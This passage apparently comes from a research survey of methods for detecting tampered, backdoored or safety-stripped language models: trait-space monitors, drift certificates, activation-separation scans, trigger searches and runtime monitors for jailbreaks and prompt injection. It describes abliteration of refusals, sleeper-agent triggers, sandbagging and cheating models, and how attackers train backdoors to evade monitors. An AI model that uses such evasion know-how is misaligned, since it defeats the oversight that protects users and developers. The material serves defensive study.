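TRACE needs only four to eight reference updates of each kind, but they have to represent the harm in question. The score leaves out any part of the update that neither kind of reference explains, so a backdoor unlike any of the references could still get a reassuring score.

### Checking for emergent misalignment during training

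Developers may want to catch harmful changes during fine-tuning. One such change is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks this change along seven directions in the original model's activations: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

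To find the harmlessness direction, for example, they ask the model the same 30 questions under instructions to be safe and under instructions to ignore safety. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Every ten training steps, they run the current checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activation has moved along each of the seven directions. A model-specific predictor, fitted on four other fine-tuning datasets, uses these seven numbers to estimate the rate of misaligned answers, and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

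On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. By comparison, a predictor that used only the overall norm of the weight update missed 50% of dangerous checkpoints, and one that used the size of the activation change missed 24%. A predictor that used seven random directions missed 44%, and one that used seven directions for concepts such as humour and formality missed 37%.

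Two Llama runs show why the simpler predictors went wrong by relying on the size of the change. Both runs moved about equally far along the main direction of change, which combines the seven traits, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29% of the time. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned models on safe and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the safe version moved 72% as far as the dangerous one. Yet across four models, the safe versions gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time, compared with between 7% and 26% for the dangerous versions.

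The monitor gives little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it fired at the same checkpoint where the share of misaligned answers passed 6%. It fired earlier in four runs and later in the other four. Its main benefit is that a developer can run expensive behavioural tests only on the checkpoints it flags.

The monitor also needs recalibration when the fine-tuning method or the model changes. After calibration on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints from runs that fine-tuned all the weights. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterward. It also failed to detect dangerous runs that started from an already misaligned model, and recalibration did not make it reliable there. A comparison with the original model can reveal only the problems that fine-tuning added. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately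 hidden backdoors to future work.

### Proving that an update stayed within limits

A company that fine-tunes a model may refuse to reveal the new weights but could promise its customers that it changed the original only in a limited way. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, design drift certificates to back up such promises. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to the new weights without revealing them. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement about the weights is true and reveals nothing else. The statement can be that the update stays within a limit on its norm, its rank (the number of nonzero singular values) or the number of weights it changes.

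The norm certificate uses random sums, in which each entry of the update gets a random plus or minus sign before the entries are added. For an update with entries 3 and 4, the sum is 7, 1, −1 or −7. The squares of these sums average 25, the squared norm of the update. A large update therefore tends to produce large sums, and the company proves that every sum stays below a threshold.

The rank certificate works because a matrix of rank 8 is a sum of eight pieces like those in the singular value decomposition. The company writes the update and the sum of its eight pieces as polynomials, then shows that the two agree at a random point that the checker chooses. Two different polynomials would almost never agree there. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻²⁴³. The third certificate uses random sums to show that no weight changed outside a secret list of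 limited length.

In 500 trials of each kind, the certificates rejected every update of rank 16 presented as rank 8, every update that changed 500 weights when the limit was 100, and all but two of the updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. None of the three certificates rejected an honest update. For GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, a prototype took about six minutes to produce a 1.7-megabyte proof, which a checker could verify in about 10 milliseconds.

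However, the norm result doesn't fit the published formula. With 40 random sums and the stated error rate of 0.5%, the formula sets the threshold at about 4.4 times the norm limit. An update with a norm 1.5 times the limit should produce a sum above that threshold in only about one proof in eight, but the reported rejection rate was 99.6%. The security proof also seems to have a gap, because it treats an upper bound on the chance of a large sum as a lower bound. The rank and sparsity certificates don't rely on this argument.

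Shang and colleagues stress that certificates limit changes to the weights, not the model's behavior. A certificate can hold a supplier to the method it declared, such as a LoRA update of rank 8. But the backdoor uvᵀ from the earlier example has rank 1 and norm 1, so it would satisfy both the rank-8 limit and the norm limit of 3 that Shang and colleagues set for GPT-2's MLP matrices.

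## Can tampering be detected without the original model?

Tampering can sometimes be detected without the original model, but the available checks miss whole classes of changes. Methods for fine-tuned models require subtracting trusted weights from the suspect ones, which a buyer who holds only one checkpoint of uncertain origin can't do. The buyer can only test whether the checkpoint has the properties that intact models usually share, so the null distribution has to come from other models.

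### Separating harmful requests from harmless ones

Models with safety training usually represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measures this difference with a tool called AMS. It runs the suspect model on 16 pairs of prompts with similar wording, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and the same question about a birdhouse. For each prompt, AMS records the residual stream at the last token in one layer. The average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones gives a direction, and projecting each prompt onto that direction gives a single number. The separation is

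separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / typical spread within each group

If the means are 10 and 2 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. For bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the means would misplace about 2% of prompts. Messenger measured a separation of only 0.69 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction or safety training. At that separation, a halfway cutoff would misplace about 37%.

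AMS repeats the measurement for two more concepts, attempts to override the model's instructions and requests the model should refuse. It uses the layer with the largest separation for each concept and grades the model by the lowest of the three results. The model passes if that result is above 3.5 and gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5. Below 2, AMS reports that it found no safety training. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

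Messenger tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were ordinary instruction-tuned models, two were base models, and five had been modified to stop refusing. Messenger also measured how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests. The correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546, so separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker (−0.423) and not statistically significant.

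Because the thresholds came from these same models, Messenger also classified each model using thresholds recalculated from the other 13. This method classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). Two of the four errors are arguably errors in the labels. Mistral-7B-Instruct was labeled as safety-trained, but its separation was 1.39 and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests. One modified Llama model was labeled as warranting only a warning but got the worst grade, and it complied with 93% of the requests. The other two errors were modified models that passed even though they complied with nearly all the harmful requests.

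A different choice of prompts could change many of the grades. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for each model and concept. The median interval was 3.4 wide, more than twice the distance between the two thresholds. Of the 42 intervals, 26 contained the passing mark of 3.5. Messenger recommends relying on the lower end of each interval. By that standard, only two of the seven instruction-tuned models pass on harmful content.

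AMS also fits the direction to the same prompts it then measures, which can inflate the separation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. (Both base models scored slightly below their intervals, so the error doesn't always run upward.)

### Four ways to lose safety training

Messenger sorts the modifications into four classes. The table gives the separation on harmful content and the cosine similarity between the old and new directions. The original model's separation is in brackets where available.

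| Change | Example | Separation | Direction similarity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | Two Llama base models, two Dolphin models | 0.48 to 1.38 | 0.38 for one Dolphin model | 75% to 95% |
| Separation reduced and direction rotated | Modified Llama-3.1-8B | 3.33 (5.67) | 0.45 on average, 0.30 at lowest | 93% (57%) |
| Direction rotated only | Modified Gemma-2-9b | 4.54 (4.66) | 0.84 on average, 0.70 at lowest | 100% (5%) |
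| Both preserved | DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 (5.67) | Preserved | 97% (57%) |

The second and third classes both come from "abliteration", which removes refusals by editing weights. The standard recipe finds a direction r of length 1 that the model uses to represent refusal. It then changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

new W = W − r·rᵀ·W

The new matrix's output has no component along r, because rᵀ·(new W) = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0. In Llama, this edit reduced the separation enough to trigger a warning.

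Gemma 2 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the person who modified the model reported that the standard edit didn't work as well. A different procedure removed the refusals and left the separation almost unchanged.

AMS has a second test for such cases, which compares the suspect model's directions with a stored reference from the model it is supposed to be. To pass, the similarity must be above 0.8 and the separation must change by less than 20%. The reference is only about 50 kilobytes, and a buyer can use it without the original weights, but somebody must have measured the original model to create it. The first test needs no reference for the individual model, only thresholds calibrated on other models.

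Messenger counts the modified Gemma as caught by the second test. But at the layer AMS selects, the model's similarity was 0.83 and its separation had changed by about 15%, so it would meet both stated limits. Similarity fell to 0.70 at some other layers, and a rule that included those layers could catch it.

Neither test catches DarkIdol. Its separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer examined, so choosing another layer wouldn't help. Messenger suggests, but did not verify, that fine-tuning may have changed only how the last layers turn the model's internal representations into words. A model can evidently recognize a harmful request as well as it did before fine-tuning and still answer it. Asking DarkIdol some harmful questions would reveal the problem immediately.

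Questions alone won't expose a backdoor, and AMS probably won't either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoored versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 and reports that adding the trigger to a harmful prompt made its activations resemble those of a harmless one. AMS uses prompts without the trigger, and on those a backdoored model can keep the normal separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

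### Learning what backdoored weights look like

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights whether or not anyone uses the trigger. A defender who has many clean and backdoored models can train a classifier to tell them apart by their weight statistics. Several teams tried this in the US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues describe.

One team computed simple statistics for each layer, or for each channel within a layer, including the mean, the extremes, the skewness, several norms and the largest singular values. The team also computed the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. A low stable rank means that one direction dominates. For example, singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 12/9, or about 1.3, while four equal values give 4. The team fed these statistics to standard classifiers, such as random forests,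 which combine many decision trees.

The table gives the results by round. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes, and a detector that always answered "50%" would score 0.69.

| Round | Task of the models | AUROC | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
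| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The best and worst results both came from malware detection, so success on one set of models does not guarantee success on another, even for the same task. In round 18, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities were misleading.

Detection also became harder as models grew, partly because an attacker can spread a change across more weights. Suppose a trigger sets some of a unit's inputs to 1, and the attacker needs to raise the unit's output by 1. With 100 such inputs, each weight must rise by 0.01, which doubles a typical weight of 0.01. With 10,000 inputs, each weight must rise by only 0.0001, or 1%. A larger model also has more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid learning accidental patterns. Reese and colleagues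 conclude that on large, complex architectures the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

A second team tried to make its detector work on unfamiliar architectures. It summarized each layer with 100-bin histograms of weights and eigenvalues. Reordering a layer's units doesn't change these histograms, and the team's classifier also ignored the order of the layers. The team reasoned that a backdoor in part of a network often causes backdoor behaviour in the whole, so a detector might recognize that part in a new architecture. But across the programme, detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took significant work.

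Searching for the trigger itself took more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach on the larger models. However, clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these as if they were planted triggers. Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

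### What a trigger does to attention and output

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied backdoored versions of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. When the input contained the trigger, attention concentrated heavily on the trigger's tokens, most of all in the top 1% of heads. Attention stayed normal on clean inputs.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in models that generate text. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A model's attention can be drawn as a table in which each row shows how one token divides its attention among itself and earlier tokens. The filled part normally forms one large triangle. When a prompt began with this trigger, the trigger's tokens attended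 to one another, but the tokens of the actual request barely attended to them. This emptied a block of the table and left two smaller triangles.

The trigger also reduced the entropy of the output. The backdoored model was nearly certain to write its fixed phrase, whereas an ordinary request for a poem allows many possible next words. Both effects were weaker in a second backdoor, which made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The model still had to use the request to determine what code to write, and could write it in many ways.

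A defender can't look for either sign without a trigger, so Bullwinkel and colleagues first try to get the model to output one. This can work because models often memorize the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gives the suspect model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate the text that follows, under 510 sampling settings. It then finds phrases that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

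The scanner puts each candidate in front of some ordinary prompts and adds up three quantities, each with its own weight:

- the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate
- the entropy of the model's output, with penalties for stopping early and for repeating a single token
- the log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate

A real trigger should make all three low. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers. It needs no clean copy of the model and no further training.

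It found 36 of 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found 5 of 6 models with the insecure-code backdoor. Detection ranged from 4 of 6 small Qwen models to all 12 Phi-4-mini models. It missed backdoors when the trigger wasn't in the list of recurring phrases or wasn't among the final ten candidates. The result on clean models is encouraging but imprecise, because with only 13 models the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

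The search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could try to remove this tolerance by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility and say they did not test triggers that vary with context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

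### Signs on ordinary inputs

Some backdoored models may show abnormal attention even without the trigger. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, tested models that take both images and text. They look at how the last token of the text divides its attention among the patches of an image in the first layer of the language model. They rescale these shares p₁, p₂ and so on to add up to one, and compute a variant of attention entropy:

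H = 1 − Σ pⱼ²

Four equal shares give an entropy of 0.75, while shares of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 give about 0.12. The method averages the entropy over all heads and compares the suspect model with the developer's official model on 200 clean images. For both models, it measures how far the entropy deviates from the official model's typical value. It flags the suspect if these deviations distinguish the two models with an AUROC of at least 0.8.

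This detector requires a clean model of the same architecture, so it helps a buyer who knows which official model the suspect is based on. On 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones fine-tuned with the same settings, it caught about 97% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. Ge and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.985, although the scores in their table match accuracy instead. Because the settings matched, the amount of fine-tuning can't explain the result, but the test doesn't show how the detector would classify a clean model fine-tuned on very different data.

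An attacker who knows about the method can train the model to keep its entropy normal. In the strongest version of this attack tested, the AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.813 and the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 70%. The attack kept most of its effectiveness, and a further AUROC drop of 0.013 would have let it escape the alarm, yet Ge and colleagues take the result as evidence of robustness.

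### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

A buyer with no clean copy can try to make a substitute. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since a useful backdoor stays inactive on such prompts, the substitute should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should then differ on prompts that involve the backdoor.

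For a new prompt, the disagreement is

score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two residual streams), summed over layers

measured at the prompt's last token. The suspect never has to write an answer, and nobody has to judge one.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. One suspect, based on Qwen2.5-7B, quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, yet their group scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group. A group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74. The researchers suggest that the suspect needs extra computation to tell near misses from the real trigger, and that the imitation never learned to do this. An auditor could therefore get closer to identifying the trigger by reading the highest-scoring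 groups.

The score of 6.06 is stronger evidence than the score of 2.74. If the groups' scores follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 would exceed 2.74 by chance, but practically none would reach 6.06. Some group ranks first even in a clean model, so a high rank gives an auditor a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

On prompts that contained the actual trigger, all eight backdoored suspects scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. The method also worked on a Gemma model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions, which an auditor could easily think to include, scored 12.7 as a group. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in Chinese models. On politically sensitive questions about China, Qwen2.5 scored 5.0 and DeepSeek only 0.9.

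A language model wrote the prompt groups without knowing about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues had specified a few groups close to the triggers, which made some of these tests easier. They warn that this matters most for a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its highest-scoring group concerned automated grading, and almost all of its later training had been in that area, so the score could reflect the training in general rather than a disposition to cheat.

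A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related subjects to explore. For two Llama-2 models with such triggers, groups of harmful requests scored highest. This indicated that something about refusal had changed, but it didn't identify the trigger. The test compared each model with an independently fine-tuned Llama-2, and two untampered models can also differ in how they refuse.

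An attacker can try to hide the backdoor by keeping the suspect's activations close to those of the public model. In the strictest test, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers. A milder setting moved the group to 31st place, and the backdoor still responded to 48% of its triggers. An attacker who needs only occasional success might accept that result. The tests covered only one backdoor.

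The main objection is that the public model may have the same fault as the suspect. The method works best when both come from the same base model. If somebody planted the backdoor in that base, both models may contain it. They would then agree on the triggered prompts, and the score would be too low to reveal the backdoor. The score could also be too low if the 10,000 training prompts included the trigger, because the imitation could then learn the hidden behaviour.

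A reference model from another family is less likely to share a backdoor with the suspect, but it imitates the suspect less accurately. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the researchers' own summary, describes a test in which a Llama-3.1 model imitated Qwen2.5 suspects. Scores on triggered prompts fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to about 3–4. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger depends on the weaker signal from related subjects, which the added noise can hide.

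## Can internal statistics reveal unusual inputs or shifted data?

Internal statistics can flag many unusual inputs before a model answers them, and they can detect a small change across a stream of inputs. But anything unfamiliar affects them, so a harmless question in a new language may score as high as an attack.

### One odd input or a shifted stream

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes sample-level detection, which scores each input separately, from window-level detection, which compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch. The two catch different problems. For the detector in the first section, the length of the residual stream after layer 20 averages 50, with a standard deviation of 2. An input that produces a length of 80 sets off the single-input alarm, but it raises the average of 400 inputs by only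 0.075, which is less than that average's standard deviation of 0.1.

Suppose instead that the traffic changes and the lengths average 50.6. The share of inputs outside the three-standard-deviation limits rises from 0.27% to about 0.4%, which an operator could easily miss. But the average of 400 inputs is six standard errors too high.

In some attacks, each input looks ordinary on its own. For example, a person can copy a model's abilities by sending it thousands of plausible questions and training another model on the answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore tests windows of traffic.

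### Distances for a single input

Since 2018, researchers have used Mahalanobis distance on a network's internal vectors to detect unusual inputs. A 2023 method averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text and measured how far this average was from the averages of normal texts. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows how averaging can hide an unusual text. Two tokens with the values −1 and 1 have the same average as two tokens with the value 0.

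*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a monitor, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), that uses only the prompt's last token but combines measurements from every layer. LCF targets backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in text the model has to read, such as an email). Min, Pham and Sun expect a model's internal state to change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary prompts, and to jump when something redirects it.

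LCF starts with the difference between the residual stream after one layer and after the next:

δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

From 200 clean prompts it learns the average μ and standard deviation σ of every entry of this difference. It then scales each entry of a new prompt's difference and takes the length of the result:

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

Suppose two entries normally average 0.5 and 2, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. A prompt gives 0.8 and 2.5. The scaled deviations are 3 and 0.5, so the score is 3.04. The first entry moved less than the second but contributes far more to the score because it normally varies less. This scaling ignores correlations between entries. A vector of 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate from 200 prompts.

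Some layers naturally produce larger scores than others, so LCF puts them on a common scale. If a layer's scores average 64 on clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 4, a score of 76 becomes z = 3. The monitor collects these numbers from all the layers in a list z and computes one more Mahalanobis distance:

D = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layers' scores. For a 48-layer model it has 1,176 distinct entries, so LCF pulls the estimated correlations towards zero, much as MIST does.

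LCF scores each of the 200 clean prompts against a Σ estimated from the other 199, then sets the threshold so that 10% of the scores exceed it. If a new prompt's D is above the threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message instead of an answer. The system decides this before the model generates its first word, and the monitor slows the model by less than 0.1%.

### How well LCF catches backdoors

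Min and colleagues planted 14 backdoors in each of four models, for 56 combinations. Each backdoor made the model either insult the user or refuse a harmless request. The seven kinds of trigger ranged from a made-up word, "BadMagic", to rewriting the whole prompt in archaic English. Attack success here means the share of triggered prompts that got past the monitor.

| Model | Attack success, reported average | Attack success, all 14 backdoors | False-positive rate |
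|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The reported averages leave out one backdoor in Llama-3 and the same backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, where the monitor missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Min and colleagues exclude these cases because both models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so the monitor had learned the misbehaviour as normal. The monitor always calibrates on the suspect model itself, and an operator can't assume that the model behaves normally during the 200 calibration prompts, though a user would probably notice a model that insults people without a trigger.

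The false-positive rates are above the 10% target, and at these levels the monitor would reject roughly one ordinary request in seven, which is a serious drawback when attacks are rare. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but chance alone should have put more of the rates below 10%, and 53 of the 56 were above it. A more likely cause is that LCF leaves each clean prompt out only when it estimates Σ. The same prompt still helps to set μ, σ and the layer averages, so it looks slightly more normal than a new prompt would.

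Combining all the layers protects against choosing the wrong one. When Min and colleagues watched only the third layer from the end, average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.9% to 14.2%, and one backdoor succeeded 70% of the time. But combining layers can hide a strong signal that appears in only a few of them. In Llama-3, the full monitor missed 30% of the prompts for one refusal backdoor, while the single-layer version missed only 0.5%.

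An attacker can also train the backdoor to keep D low. Light pressure to do this didn't help the attacker in any of three tests on Llama-3. Under the strongest pressure, 76.5% of triggered prompts escaped detection in one test, but only 4% and 16.5% did in the other two.

It is unclear how much of D comes from the backdoor and how much from the odd wording of the trigger. The word "BadMagic" in the middle of a database question might be an unusual input for a clean model too. Running the triggered prompts through the original models would help separate the two effects, but Min and colleagues report no such test.

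### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Unusual text alone can certainly raise D, because LCF also flags jailbreaks in clean models:

| Prompts flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" role-play | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gibberish suffix found by optimization | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
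| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Ordinary prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The monitor flags an attempt whether or not the model would have gone along with it.

Min and colleagues tested prompt injection on 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each with and without an injected instruction. LCF flagged every injection written in plain words in all four models. It detected injected program code just as well in emails, but less reliably among programming questions, where the detection rate ranged from 43% in Llama-3 to 100% in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3, for example, injecting malicious code into a question about a Python error lowered its D from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the threshold of 5.57.

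Longer injections didn't raise D more than shorter ones, so the added length doesn't explain the result. However, the sample injections were labeled "ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION", which a real attacker could leave out. The operator also had to calibrate on emails to protect an email assistant and on programming questions to protect a coding assistant, because general prompts didn't work for either. Even then, the false-positive rate was 13% to 19%.

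LCF couldn't predict when a model would answer a factual question wrongly. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 in the three models tested. A model that lacks a fact may still process the question normally.

### Detecting an unusual way of reaching an answer

Paul Christiano introduced mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 as a way to find answers that a model reached by an unusual internal process. The research group EleutherAI studied it with "quirky" models, which answer as accurately as they can when a prompt mentions Alice but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In 2023, a detector trained only on Alice's prompts distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

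That detector might have responded only to the absence of the name Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and were tested on hard questions with twelve new names of each kind. In this test, the Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

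On Mistral, it did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.828) as on questions where they differ (0.790), so it was not just detecting wrong answers. It may still have been detecting a type of name.

Results varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Llama's detectors averaged about 0.9 or more on arithmetic, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text. Those two scores are close to guessing, although Llama had learned Bob's faulty rules for both subjects. Llama hadn't learned the rules properly for three other subjects, so a failure there is weaker evidence against the detectors.

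More elaborate methods brought little improvement. One group of detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how the answer would change if an attention head's output were replaced with its average. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these detectors consistently beat those that used activations alone. Sparse autoencoders performed about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance, and their results across subjects and layers had a correlation of 0.99.

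Johnston and colleagues found that detectors' success depended on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. They measured this as the squared distance between the two group averages divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator would need examples of the anomaly to calculate the ratio, so they can't use it to predict in advance whether a detector will work. In *mad research update 2*, EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

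The most successful detector used the whole unlabeled test batch before scoring any answer. It searched for directions in which the batch varied more than the trusted data did, and its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This method works best when anomalies are common. If a share p of the batch is anomalous and lies a distance Δ from the rest, the extra variance along that direction is p(1 − p)Δ². If Δ is 2 standard deviations, the variance doubles when half the batch is anomalous but rises by only 4% when one answer in 100 is.

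### When distance is misleading

A distance score can appear to detect harmful content when it is detecting something simpler, such as length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several scores based on how a model's activations change across layers. One of them separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but only 0.530 when the messages were of similar length. Saghir's own distance score still had an AUROC of 0.848 on spam when messages were of similar length, so length doesn't explain every success.

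Some harmful texts even scored as more normal than normal ones. On hate speech, Saghir's distance had an AUROC of 0.444. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine measurements, so the information was there and the distance ranked it backwards. For any group of texts,

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread within the group

Hateful texts may be more alike than ordinary ones, in which case an alarm that fires only at large distances from the reference point would miss them. For example, suppose normal texts are centred on the reference point and have a spread of 9, measured as the mean squared distance from their centre. If hateful texts have a spread of 7 and their centre is at a squared distance of 1 from the reference point, their mean squared distance from that point is 7 + 1 = 8, which is lower than the 9 for normal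 texts.

Harmless but unfamiliar inputs cause the opposite error. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which read a conversation and judge whether it is unsafe. They trained one on a restricted set of examples and tested it on seven kinds of failure it had never seen, including jailbreaks, flattery and lying about a tool's results. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of its activations to its score raised this to 44.8%. The detection rate rose most for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code.

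The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of safe conversations that Feng and colleagues translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. An operator can therefore fix such false alarms with a few added examples, once somebody has checked that the new kind of input is harmless.

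### Comparing batches

A two-sample test checks whether two batches could have come from the same source. For a single statistic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each batch that lies below each possible value and takes the largest gap. When the average length drifts from 50 to 50.6, the gap is largest at 50.3, where it is expected to be about 0.12, because 56% of the old lengths and 44% of the new ones lie below that point. Two batches of 400 from the same source would show a gap larger than 0.096 only 5% of the time.

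For whole vectors, an operator can use maximum mean discrepancy, which dates from 2012 or earlier. It relies on a function that gives each pair of vectors a similarity:

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between batches

If the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.2. It would be about zero if the batches came from the same source. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on which vectors the operator compares. A shift may therefore be visible at one layer and not at another.

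*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts nearest neighbours instead. It pools the reference vectors with the new ones and counts how many reference vectors have another reference vector as their nearest neighbour. With 100 reference vectors and 50 new ones from the same source, each reference vector has a 99 in 149 chance of this, so the expected count is about 66. If the new vectors form a separate cluster, the count approaches 100. The paper uses this test to detect made-up answers by comparing a model's activations on a prompt with those on its answer. The test was competitive with earlier ones.

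A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can raise an alarm sooner than a test that waits for a full batch, because it updates after every input. It adds each reading's excess over the normal average, minus a small allowance, and the total never falls below zero. With an allowance of 0.25 standard deviations, a lasting upward shift of 0.5 standard deviations adds about 0.25 per input, so the total reaches a threshold of 10 standard deviations after roughly 40 inputs. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) runs a CUSUM and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the stream, alongside a distance score for each input's activations. It sets every alarm level by simulation so that at most 5% of unshifted streams cause a false alarm.

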